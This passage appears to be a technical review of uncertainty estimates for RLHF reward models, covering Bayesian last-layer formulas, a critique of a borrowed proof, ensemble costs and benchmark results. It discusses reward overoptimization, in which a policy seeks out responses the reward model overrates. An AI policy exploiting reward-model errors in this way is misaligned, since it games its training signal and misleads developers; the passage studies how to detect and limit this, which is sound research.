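The mistake matters if the first coordinate starts to vary between responses. Suppose a policy finds a response with embedding (5, 1) and a developer compares it with one at (3, 1). The difference in reward is twice the first weight, which could have any value. The uncertainty of this difference is 0.07 under M and 2.0 under H.

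In the other direction, the uncertainty from M is at most √2 times the uncertainty from H for the same λ and b, because zzᵀ never exceeds twice the sum of the two responses' own outer products. A high value from M therefore implies a high value from H, but a low value from M can be falsely reassuring. The second row of the table, with 0.14 from M against 0.10 from H, is close to the limit.

The difference matrix also has a problem when applied to a single response. In the example, a response with embedding (3, 2) gets an uncertainty of 3.0, almost all of it from the first coordinate. If every response to that prompt has a first coordinate of 3, the uncertainty from that coordinate does not affect which response is best. Applying H to the difference between (3, 2) and a reference response at (3, 0) gives an uncertainty of 0.2.

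*RewardUQ* computes the uncertainty of each response separately. It combines the upper end of the first response's interval with the lower end of the second's to find the highest plausible probability that the first response beats the second. For the training pair (3, 1) and (3, 0), the two uncertainties are about 3.0 each and add up to 6.0, but the uncertainty of the reward difference is only 0.1. Embeddings of two responses to the same prompt may well be similar, and when they are, intervals built this way can make a well-supported preference appear doubtful.

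### Does the borrowed proof cover comparisons?

Theorem 3.1 appears to guarantee that M works for preference data, which conflicts with the example. The conflict comes from a proof step that Zhang and colleagues borrow from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017). The following analysis of that step is my own, not a published result.

Li and colleagues study bandits whose rewards can be yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a visitor clicks on an article. Each observation consists of one feature vector e and one outcome, and in the logistic case the probability of a yes is σ(w* · e). To bound the error in the estimated weights, they define

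G(w) = Σ [σ(w · e) − σ(w* · e)] e

G adds up the gaps between the predictions made with weights w and those made with the true weights w*. As long as the sigmoid's slope stays above a positive number κ, moving w away from w* in any direction the feature vectors cover changes G noticeably. At the estimated weights, G equals the accumulated noise in the outcomes, which can be bounded theoretically. A small G therefore means the estimated weights are close to the true ones.

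Zhang and colleagues apply this argument with two terms for each comparison, one for the preferred response and one for the other. But a comparison has a single outcome, and the two predicted probabilities always add up to 1. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the two terms combine into

G(w) = Σ [σ(w · z) − σ(w* · z)] z

where z is the embedding difference. In the example, z is always (0, 1), so changing the first weight from 0 to 1,000 leaves G exactly the same. The error that the proof is supposed to bound, measured with M, meanwhile grows by more than 42,000. A small G therefore says nothing about the first weight, and the inequality in the proof cannot hold for M in general. The noise in the two terms is not independent either, as one is always the negative of the other.

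The lemma does apply if each comparison counts as one observation with feature vector z. It then gives a bound based on the sum of zzᵀ, in agreement with Zhu and colleagues. Li and colleagues also require the smallest eigenvalue of this sum to be at least 1, so the data must cover every direction to some minimum extent. Adding λI to the sum can make up for missing coverage, but the bound then needs an extra term for the size of the true weights, as in Xu and colleagues' bound.

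This removes the theoretical guarantee that M measures reward error. M may still help detect unfamiliar responses, but only experiments can show how well it tracks real errors.

### What has to be set by hand

The choice of λ hardly affects the uncertainty in directions with plenty of data, but it completely determines the uncertainty in directions with none. A dataset of 2,000 comparisons can cover at most 2,000 directions, so with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the uncertainty in at least 2,096 directions depends on λ alone. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the uncertainty in those directions ten times larger.

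The choice of λ can also change which response ranks higher. In the first example, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers B's uncertainty from 1.0 to 0.55, which raises B's lower bound to 1.05 and ranks B above A again. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the embeddings, because multiplying all of them by 10 makes the data's contribution to M 100 times larger.

In the Bayesian version, λ describes how large the head's weights are likely to be, and the same prior should determine the training penalty. The formulas in *RewardUQ* do not quite match this, because they use the same λ in the training loss, which is averaged over n comparisons, and in H, which is summed over them. To match the trained head, the λ in H would have to be n times as large, or about 62,000 times for the paper's main training dataset.

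The multiplier b determines how much uncertainty counts against a response when a developer subtracts U from the reward. In the first example, A overtakes B only if b is above 0.75. Because b multiplies every U equally, it doesn't affect which responses look most uncertain.

Theoretical values of b are too large to be useful. The lemma of Li and colleagues gives a b of about 180 for 4,096-dimensional embedding differences of length at most 1, with 100,000 comparisons and a 95 percent guarantee, even under the most favourable assumption about the sigmoid's slope. One reason is that the guarantee must hold for every direction at once, including the worst one.

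Li and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, in which b would be about 12 for the same slope and level of confidence. But their proof assumes that the direction is fixed before the labels are seen, whereas a policy searches for responses that the learned weights overrate. The bound also requires far more data. With 4,096 dimensions, meeting its condition on the smallest eigenvalue would take over 100 trillion comparisons.

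In practice, researchers tune b. Zhang and colleagues try values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b², so b is never above 3.9. They choose the value that keeps the uncertainty stable late in policy training while giving the highest reward on validation prompts. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for their multiplier but set it to 0.02 in all their experiments. These values may work well, but the resulting intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true reward with any particular probability.

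The factors p(1 − p) in H are also optional in practice. *RewardUQ* leaves them out, following earlier work on active learning, which uses a reward model to select its own training comparisons. The factors depend on the current weights, so keeping them would mean recomputing the whole sum after each update of the head. Without them, the developer can add each new comparison's zzᵀ to the existing matrix. Avoiding this recomputation matters much less for a reward model that has finished training, since the calculation then needs only one pass over the data.

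Leaving out the factors, which are at most 0.25, has the same effect as setting them to 1. When λ is negligible, this makes H at least four times too large and the stated standard deviation at most half of what the Laplace approximation gives. An interval of 1.96 stated standard deviations on either side of the mean would then contain at most about 67 percent of the posterior distribution, instead of 95 percent.

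A larger multiplier can correct an error that is the same for all responses, but the factors vary between comparisons. Suppose 100 comparisons have a difference of (1, 0) and a predicted probability of 0.99, and another 100 have a difference of (0, 1) and a predicted probability of 0.5. Without the factors, both weights have an uncertainty of 0.1. With them, the first weight has an uncertainty of 1.0 and the second 0.2, a fivefold difference that no single multiplier can recover.

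### A Gaussian process instead of a linear head

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the linear formula with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts values from similar training examples. They measure the similarity of two embeddings as

k(e, e′) = exp( −‖e − e′‖² / 2l² )

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The length l determines how quickly the similarity fades. The variance for a new response starts at 1 and falls according to how much the training embeddings resemble it. With a single training embedding and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the training embedding itself, 0.67 at a distance of l and nearly 1 at a distance of 3l.

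The linear formula differs because it measures coverage by direction from the origin. In the first example, an embedding of (20, 0) would have a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 2, the same ratio as for (2, 0), even though it lies far beyond any training embedding. A Gaussian process with a short l would give it the maximum variance. The Gaussian process calculation requires a matrix with a row and column for every training embedding it uses, so Zhang and colleagues used a random sample of 2,000.

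If the similarity is the dot product of two embeddings, the Gaussian process becomes Bayesian linear regression. Its standard deviation then equals Zhang and colleagues' U, with λ equal to the noise variance and b to the noise standard deviation. This regression assumes a separate numerical rating for each training response, so M is the right matrix for a reward model trained on individual ratings, which do reveal the level of each reward. The Gaussian process variant makes the same assumption, so when the data are comparisons, it can also give low uncertainty to a familiar embedding whose reward is poorly determined. Zhang and colleagues preferred the linear formula because, on summaries, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose early in policy training, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

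## What does each method cost, and what do the cheaper ensembles give up?

Running the backbone accounts for almost all of the computation needed to score a response, so the resources required for an uncertainty estimate depend mainly on how many times the backbone runs and how many copies of it stay in memory. A full ensemble of K reward models needs K runs and K copies, while the last-layer formula needs one of each and a small matrix calculation. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers also tried ensembles whose members share most of their weights. This saves a great deal of memory but limits how the members' predictions can differ.

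### Costs for a 7-billion-parameter model

A forward pass, which computes a network's output from its input, takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations for a response of 1,000 tokens. The last-layer formula then multiplies the embedding by a matrix. For d = 4,096, this adds 2 × 4,096², or about 3.4 × 10⁷, operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the forward pass. The matrix takes up 67 MB at 32-bit precision, while each additional member of a full ensemble takes up 14 GB at 16-bit precision.

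Two designs lie between these extremes. A multi-head ensemble has one backbone and several reward heads. A LoRA ensemble also has a single backbone, which is frozen, but each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the backbone's weights. The table compares ensembles of five with a single reward model and with the last-layer formula. The training column shows the compute for one pass through the training data, with a single, fully trained reward model set at 1.

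| | Training | Memory for scoring | Operations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 | 14 GB | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Full ensemble | 5 | 70 GB | 7 × 10¹³ |
| LoRA ensemble | 3.3 to 4.3 | 14.2 GB | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Multi-head ensemble | 1 | 14 GB | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Last-layer formula | 1.3 | 14.1 GB | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The training figures are based on the assumption that the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a response then takes as much compute as three forward passes. With a LoRA adapter it takes about two, because it skips computing changes for the frozen weights. Training five adapters therefore takes 3.3 times as much compute as fully training one model, or 4.3 times if the backbone must first be fully trained.

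LoRA saves much more memory than computation. An adapter changes the output of the layers it is attached to, so every later layer has to run again for each member. If the adapters were only in the top quarter of the layers, the members could share the first three quarters of the pass, and five members would need the computation of two full forward passes instead of five.

Extra reward models add a smaller share of compute in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, also runs a frozen copy of the starting policy and a value model, which predicts how much reward an unfinished response will earn. If all of these models have 7 billion weights, each response takes roughly ten forward passes' worth of compute: one to generate it, three to run the reward model, the starting policy and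 the value model, and six to update the policy and the value model. Four more reward models would add 40 percent. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, who proposed the last-layer formula for reward models, warn that querying every LoRA member can become a serious bottleneck, but by this count the extra compute is substantial rather than dominant. In best-of-n sampling, each response needs only one pass to generate and one to score, so using five reward models instead of one triples the total.

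A full ensemble may not fit in memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that they could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models, because all three had to be loaded at once. A developer with limited memory could use smaller models, but each is likely to be a worse reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models lose their gains more slowly under optimization, so an ensemble of small models has to overcome that disadvantage to offer any benefit.

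### Costs that the table leaves out

Building the coverage matrix requires a pass over the training data after the reward model is finished. For 100,000 comparisons with 1,000 tokens per response, this takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about six hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU running at 40 percent of its peak speed. Almost all of those operations go into computing the embeddings. Adding up the embeddings' 200,000 outer products takes fewer operations than scoring a single response, and inverting the matrix takes about 1 percent as many as scoring a response.

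If the backbone is frozen during training, the developer can save the embeddings along the way and skip the extra pass. Otherwise, embeddings saved early no longer match those of the finished model, and the developer has to compute them again. Developers often retrain a reward model after collecting new comparisons, and if this changes the backbone, they have to rebuild the matrix from all the data, old and new. With an ensemble, they have no matrix to rebuild but have to retrain every member.

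Tuning the penalty can take more compute than either method. In the experiments of Zhang, Ton and colleagues with simulated preferences, training a reward model took about a day on eight A100 GPUs and training a policy took about two. Trying four values of the multiplier b therefore takes about eight days instead of two, and the extra six days would be enough to train six more reward models. Ensembles that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation need similar tuning, so it does not favour either family. Ensembles that take the mean or the minimum of their members' scores have no such multiplier to tune.

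### Several heads on one backbone

A linear head for a 4,096-dimensional embedding has 4,096 weights, so adding a head takes almost no extra memory or computation. Even 4,096 heads would take only as much as the last-layer formula's matrix. But all the heads use the same embedding. If the backbone maps a careful proof and a similar-looking but wrong one to the same embedding, each head must give both proofs the same score.

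Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three heads together with their shared backbone and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The reward model and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model judged the results. After long PPO training, the gold score with three heads was similar to that with three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single model. The separate models each trained for three passes through the data, nine in total, while the multi-head model trained for one. The paper gives no measured savings in time or memory.

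This result shows that the lowest score from three heads can be a good training signal, but not that the spread between heads is a good uncertainty estimate, which is a stronger claim. Ahmed and colleagues find that probabilities computed from the lowest score are technically miscalibrated, because the model does better than predicted at high levels of certainty. They also suggest that three heads may be the best number, because more might add noise. Another explanation is that the lowest score becomes a more pessimistic estimate as heads are added. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected minimum is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three heads and 1.54 with ten.

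Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used ten heads on a version of Google's Gemma language model with about 2 billion parameters. They first trained the whole model with one head, then froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten for half an epoch. In the second stage they trained only 20,480 weights, which took 7 hours on four GPUs, compared with 51 hours for the first stage. Each training step was 3.6 times as fast as in the first stage, about what skipping the backward pass through the backbone should save. The ensemble takes 9.34 GB on disk, the same as a single model, whereas ten separate models would take about 90 GB.

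The ten heads' scores differed considerably, with a variance that averaged more than 4 on four sets of benchmark responses. The difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads did not differ only by a constant offset. Banerjee and colleagues describe the ten as independently trained reward models and attribute the variation to limited data and randomness in training. But the models share a backbone, and the nine added heads trained only briefly. Their optimizer, a variant of Adam, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With 2,060 steps and a learning rate that starts at 0.00001 and decays, no weight could move by much more than 0.01. Random starting weights for a layer of this size are typically about that large, so much of the variation may be left over from the random start.

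They then trained 80 small policies based on GPT-2, multiplying the KL penalty for each response by that response's variance, and another 80 with the ordinary penalty. According to a larger reward model, 5 percent of the policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29 percent of the others. Average reward did not differ significantly. But the typical variance was well above 1, so the method probably also made the KL penalty stronger overall. A fairer comparison, with a constant penalty of the same average strength, could show whether using each response's variance made the difference.

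### A separate LoRA adapter for each member

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W and a rank of 32, A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns. Together they have about 262,000 weights, 1.6 percent as many as W. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so an untrained adapter has no effect. The members of a LoRA ensemble therefore start with the same backbone and differ only in their heads. During training, each adapter can change the embedding in its own way, which a head on a shared backbone cannot do.

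Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared three ensemble designs with three members each: separate reward models, linear heads on a shared backbone that was also trained, and LoRA adapters with their own heads. They found that adapters alone did not work well on a backbone that had never been trained to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole backbone on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on another. This extra step adds to the training compute the LoRA ensemble needs.

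Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4 judged its responses. All three designs beat a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 responses, the separate models and the LoRA ensemble did best. With PPO, the LoRA ensemble did better than the linear heads. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, policies trained with the LoRA ensemble averaged 4.35 ± 0.12 and those trained with linear heads averaged 4.20 ± 0.10. The gap is only slightly larger than either margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the LoRA ensemble is better. The same table lists a score of 4.16 for separate reward models, even though the paper says that PPO could not be run with them.

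These comparisons used the mean of the members' scores, so they measure how much averaging improves the reward, not how well disagreement indicates error. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation gave similar results. A LoRA ensemble's mean could therefore match a full ensemble's, while its variance could be a much worse indicator of error.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, report exactly this problem. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the uncertainty from an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly and then levelled off, so it barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. They suspected that the members were too similar and added a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. It stacks the A matrices of all members into one matrix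 and computes

diversity = (sum of singular values) / (square root of the sum of squared entries)

The singular values measure how strongly the stacked matrix acts in each of several perpendicular directions. Suppose two adapters each have a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the diversity is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the diversity is 1.41.

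With the diversity term, uncertainty rose more gradually as the policy was optimized. A five-member ensemble based on Llama 2 7B reached 72.0 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons, compared with 71.0 for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5 for a single fully trained model. With a much smaller OPT model, both ensembles reached 69.7 percent and the single model 69.4, so the diversity term made no difference to accuracy. The five trained adapters together have 1.25 percent as many weights as Llama 2 7B and take up about 175 MB. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that computing the singular values slows training.

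The reported calibration errors are of little use for judging the uncertainty estimates. They are between 0.48 and 0.52 for every model, whereas a model with 70 percent accuracy that gave every choice 50 percent confidence would have an error of only about 0.2. The errors are probably this high because the calculation groups pairs by how far the preferred response outscores the other, which guarantees that the model's choices in nearly every group are either all right or all wrong.

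The diversity term can stop adapters from becoming alike during training, but it can hardly push them further apart than they start. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so five adapters with random starting values already come within about 1 percent of the maximum diversity. Different A matrices also do not guarantee different rewards. If many directions in the backbone's activations carry information about length, two adapters could use different directions and still both reward length.

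Another concern is that the training loss, as written, depends only on the members' average score. If one member scores the preferred response 4 points above the other response and a second member scores it 2 points below, the loss is the same as if both scored it 1 point above. Fitting the comparisons therefore doesn't make the members agree, even on the training pairs. Training each member on its own loss, as *RewardUQ* does in its version of the LoRA ensemble, makes disagreement a better indicator of a lack of data.

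### Estimates without separate members

The Laplace approximation described earlier for a linear head also works for adapters. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a reward model with a single LoRA adapter and then approximated the posterior distribution over the adapter's weights. The variance of a reward is

Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g

where g lists how much the reward changes with each adapter weight and Σ is the posterior covariance of those weights. If the linear head is the only trainable part, g is simply the embedding e(x, y) and Σ is H⁻¹, which gives the Bayesian last-layer formula. Including the adapter lets the estimate reflect uncertainty about how to represent the response as well as how to score it.

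This takes more compute than the last-layer formula because computing g requires a backward pass for every response, which roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring. The full covariance matrix is also too big to store for a large model. For an adapter with 17.5 million weights, about the size of each adapter in the Llama 2 ensemble, the matrix would take up 1.2 million GB, so practical versions have to approximate it.

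Yang and colleagues tested the method on a reward model with only 70 million parameters, choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the ordinary reward, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the reward improved the gold score considerably. An ensemble also did much better than a single reward model, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member did better still. In their conclusion, they also claim gains in reinforcement learning, but they report results only for best-of-n sampling.

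Their way of combining the two methods leaves out some of the uncertainty. It treats the members' errors as independent, so five members with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.2. If the members share most of their error, the true combined variance is much closer to 1. The formula also ignores how far apart the members' scores are. Five members that all give a response 2 points get the same combined variance as five whose scores range from −3 to 7, if their individual variances are the same.

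Dropout produces variation with less computation. It sets some of a network's activations to zero at random, so repeating the calculation gives a range of outputs. *RewardUQ* describes a version for models trained by direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the starting policy then gives an implied reward. The dropout comes just before the final layer, so the backbone has to run only once. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each repetition adds about 2 percent of the computation in a forward pass, although the implied reward also needs a pass through the starting policy. The size of the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer has to choose.

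Weight averaging gives the largest reduction in the computing resources an ensemble needs. In a 2024 method called WARM, Ramé and colleagues merged several reward models into one by averaging their weights. Yang and colleagues describe WARM as a more efficient alternative to ensembles, but the merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to measure.

### Why fully trained heads can stop disagreeing

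Training reward heads from different random seeds does not guarantee that their predictions will differ. Suppose the backbone is frozen, the heads are linear, and training includes L2 regularization, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² that pulls the weights toward zero. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is then the H from the Laplace approximation, which is λI plus one term for each comparison. None of those terms is negative in any direction, so the loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction and has exactly one minimum. Every head trained to convergence on the same data therefore reaches the same weights, whatever its seed. The heads then assign the same reward to any given response, even one unlike anything in the training data, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is always zero.

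Stopping training early can hide this. Two heads approach each other quickly in directions where the loss is sharply curved and slowly where it is nearly flat. The loss is nearly flat where data are scarce, so the remaining disagreement is largest in poorly covered directions, as it should be. But its size depends on how long the heads were trained. If training shrinks the gap between two heads in some direction to 37 percent of its initial size, training four times as long on the same data shrinks it to 2 percent. This could affect any ensemble of briefly trained heads, including the ten heads on Gemma.

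Without regularization, the heads keep their starting values in directions the data never cover, because nothing in the loss changes them. In covered directions they converge to the same weights, provided a finite minimum exists. Disagreement between the heads can therefore reveal a direction that never appeared in training, but not whether a direction was covered by three comparisons or a thousand.

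### When heads reproduce the last-layer formula

Two changes make the heads disagree by the right amount. The first gives each head a random prior, using the penalty described earlier that pulls it toward its own random starting weights. The second perturbs the training labels differently for each head.

The calculation is simplest for a single weight, with labels that are numerical ratings with a noise variance of 1. Let s be the sum of the squared training features, which measures how much data there are about the weight. Draw each head's prior value from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ, and add fresh noise with variance 1 to every label. The trained weight is a weighted average of the data and the prior value, so its variance across heads has two parts:

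from the random priors: λ / (λ + s)²

from the perturbed labels: s / (λ + s)²

Their sum is 1/(λ + s), the Bayesian posterior variance. The next table gives the standard deviation across heads for λ = 1 and three amounts of data. The last two columns correspond to the 3 and 99 training embeddings in the earlier two-dimensional example.

| | s = 0 | s = 3 | s = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, all heads pulled toward zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
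| Random priors only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Random priors and perturbed labels | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Last-layer formula | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Random priors alone give the right uncertainty estimate where there are no data, but the estimate falls too quickly as data are added. With 99 observations, it is only a tenth of what it should be. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* uses random priors, so it has this problem if all of its heads see the same labels. Perturbing the labels adds the missing uncertainty, which is how much the trained weight would have changed if the label noise had been different.

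For comparisons, the match is approximate. The labels can be perturbed by training a first head, then redrawing every label from its predicted probabilities for each further head. Alternatively, each comparison can be given a random weight of 0 or 2, as in Gleave and Irving's resampling. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, either method adds about as much variation as the Laplace approximation requires. If the heads also have random priors, they approximate samples from the Bayesian linear head's posterior, and the variance of their predicted rewards for a new response approaches eᵀH⁻¹e as more heads are added.

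An ensemble of linear heads built this way therefore gives a noisy estimate of the variance from the last-layer formula. With ten heads, the relative error of that estimate is 47 percent. Reducing it to about 2 percent takes roughly 4,096 heads, whose weights take up as much memory as the matrix. Either option needs little memory and compute compared with the backbone, so the formula's main advantage here is precision. Heads are still useful where the formula does not apply directly, for example when each head is a small nonlinear network.

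The two methods also share the formula's limits, since both use only one embedding of each response. Members of a full ensemble can represent the response differently, and LoRA members can do so to a lesser extent, but each member then needs its own forward pass. Adapters and extra heads all start from a single pretrained backbone, so they cannot provide the diversity that comes from separate pretraining runs.

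## Which estimate is the better guide to a reward model's errors?

A useful uncertainty estimate is high for responses the reward model scores wrongly and low for those it scores correctly. Researchers have checked this on fixed sets of responses that people had already compared or rated, and on the responses a policy produces during training. Policy training is the harder test, because the policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. In both settings, the main comparisons tend to change the reward model along with the uncertainty estimate, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in results.

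### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* is the most direct comparison on fixed data. It covers four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, each a neural network with two layers of 128 units
- an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head
- dropout, repeated 20 times, in a model trained by direct preference optimization
- a Bayesian linear head, which uses the last-layer formula with the matrix H of embedding differences.

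The researchers built these methods on two families of language models. The Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general-purpose. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained to predict rewards on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers used LoRA and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods take more compute. They trained every method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the dataset for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tested the methods on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

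Each method gives every response an interval that extends β times the uncertainty above and below its reward. A judgment about a pair is correct if the preferred response has the higher reward, and confident if the two intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs judged confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate is the share judged confidently but incorrectly.

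Suppose a method gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and 200 wrong, and is confident about 500 of the right judgments and 40 of the wrong ones. Its confident-true rate is 50 percent and its confident-false rate is 4 percent. About 7 percent of its confident judgments are wrong, compared with 35 percent of the others.

### What the ranking score measures

*RewardUQ* combines these counts into a ranking score. With T right and F wrong judgments, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

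RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

If α is 0, the score is the share of right judgments that are confident minus the share of wrong judgments that are confident, whatever the overall accuracy. If α is 1, both terms are divided by the total number of pairs, so accuracy matters much more. The researchers chose α = 0.2 as a compromise. With that value, the score in the example is 500/840 − 40/360, or 0.48.

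Some variations on the example show how the score behaves:

| | Right | Wrong | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 200 | 500 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Same model, narrower intervals | 800 | 200 | 700 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Same model, always confident | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
| More accurate model, always confident | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.62 |

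The model in the last row has no uncertainty estimate, yet it gets the highest score because its rewards are more accurate. A high ranking score can therefore come from a better reward model, a better uncertainty estimate or both. In this example, narrowing the intervals also raises the score, although the order of the responses from least to most uncertain stays the same.

Intervals can also fail to overlap because two rewards are far apart. Suppose a method gave every response the same uncertainty, set so that pairs with a reward difference of 3 counted as confident and pairs with a difference of 0.5 did not. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities are accurate, the model would be right on about 95 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second. Its confident judgments would be right more often even though the uncertainty estimate contained no information. *RewardUQ* does not include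 such a constant estimate as a baseline, so its scores do not show how much each method adds to the reward difference alone.

*RewardUQ* also measures expected calibration error, by grouping pairs by predicted probability and averaging the gaps between the predictions and people's choices. If a model gives the first response an 80 percent chance of being preferred in each of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 70, the gap is 0.1. The calculation includes every pair in both orders, which avoids the grouping problem that inflated the calibration errors reported by Zhai and colleagues.

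A separate measure, the expected bound calibration error, counts only how far the actual share falls outside the average bounds of the probability intervals. If the lower bound in those 100 pairs averages 0.75 and the actual share is 0.7, the error is 0.05. If the lower bound averages 0.6, the error is zero. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the actual share, so a method can get a perfect result with intervals too wide to be useful. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01, so calibration did little to distinguish them.

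### The starting model matters more than the method

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better when UltraFeedback was the training set. The researchers had also used UltraFeedback to tune each method's hyperparameters, so the linear head might lead on the other datasets partly because its hyperparameters carried over well.

The choice of starting model mattered more. The linear head and the ensemble of small heads, which both use a frozen backbone, did much better with Skywork models than with general-purpose Qwen3 models. On the Qwen3 models, both did worse than LoRA and dropout, whose training also adapts the layers below the head. Zhang and colleagues' argument for concentrating on the last layer depends on the backbone having learned a broadly useful representation from ordinary text. *RewardUQ*'s results suggest that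 the backbone also needs training on preferences before a simple head can make good use of its embeddings.

The developers of the Skywork models used over 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. The matrix H covers only the comparisons used to train the new head, so it leaves out most of the preference data behind the final reward. The Skywork models made the rewards more accurate, which raises the ranking score regardless of the uncertainty estimate. But the researchers also report a better balance between confident right and confident wrong judgments.

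As models got larger, the ranking score improved by less and less. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose.

The linear head's lead is also hard to interpret because the methods used different interval widths. The multiplier β was 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the linear head. If two responses have the same uncertainty u, the head ensemble is confident when their rewards differ by more than 4u, and the linear head is confident when they differ by more than u.

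For an ensemble with normally distributed scores, an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean covers about 95 percent of the distribution. The linear head's interval extends only half of its stated standard deviation on either side. Because *RewardUQ* omits the factors p(1 − p), that stated standard deviation is at most half the posterior one in directions that the training data cover well, so the interval there covers at most about 20 percent of the posterior distribution. A judgment that counts as confident for the linear head might not count as confident for an ensemble with the same underlying uncertainty.

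The comparison also leaves out the strongest kind of ensemble, in which each member is a fully trained reward model. It does not test the coverage matrix M of Zhang and colleagues, which sums single embeddings instead of differences. The researchers avoided policy training to keep its complications out of the comparison.

### Sorting responses by uncertainty alone

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, sorted test responses by estimated uncertainty, kept the less uncertain half and measured how well the reward model predicted the ratings in that half. This test does not depend on reward differences or interval multipliers. The ratings were for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. Each reward model consisted of a small head on an existing reward model based on Llama 3.

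They compared ensembles and dropout with several kinds of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to set the width of an interval. The aim is for a chosen share of actual ratings, 90 percent in this case, to fall inside. Their own method, UARM, works in four steps:

1. Train the head to predict a series of quantiles, which divide the range of plausible ratings for a response into slices of equal probability.
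2. For each held-out response, find the smallest number of neighbouring slices that covers the actual rating, always taking the narrowest such block.
3. Choose the number of slices that is enough for 90 percent of the held-out responses. With 999 of them, this is the 900th smallest number.
4. For a new response, use the width of the narrowest block with that many slices as the uncertainty.

The next table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. A higher R² and a lower mean squared error are better.

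| Method used to select the half | HelpSteer, R² | UltraFeedback, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² | UltraFeedback, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 | 0.949 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 | 0.473 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 | 0.406 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.383 |

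Deep ensembles had a higher R² than dropout on all three datasets, and UARM had the highest. Pan and colleagues list a last-layer method, variational Bayesian last layers, among their baselines but report no result for it, so the table doesn't show how last-layer estimates compare with ensembles.

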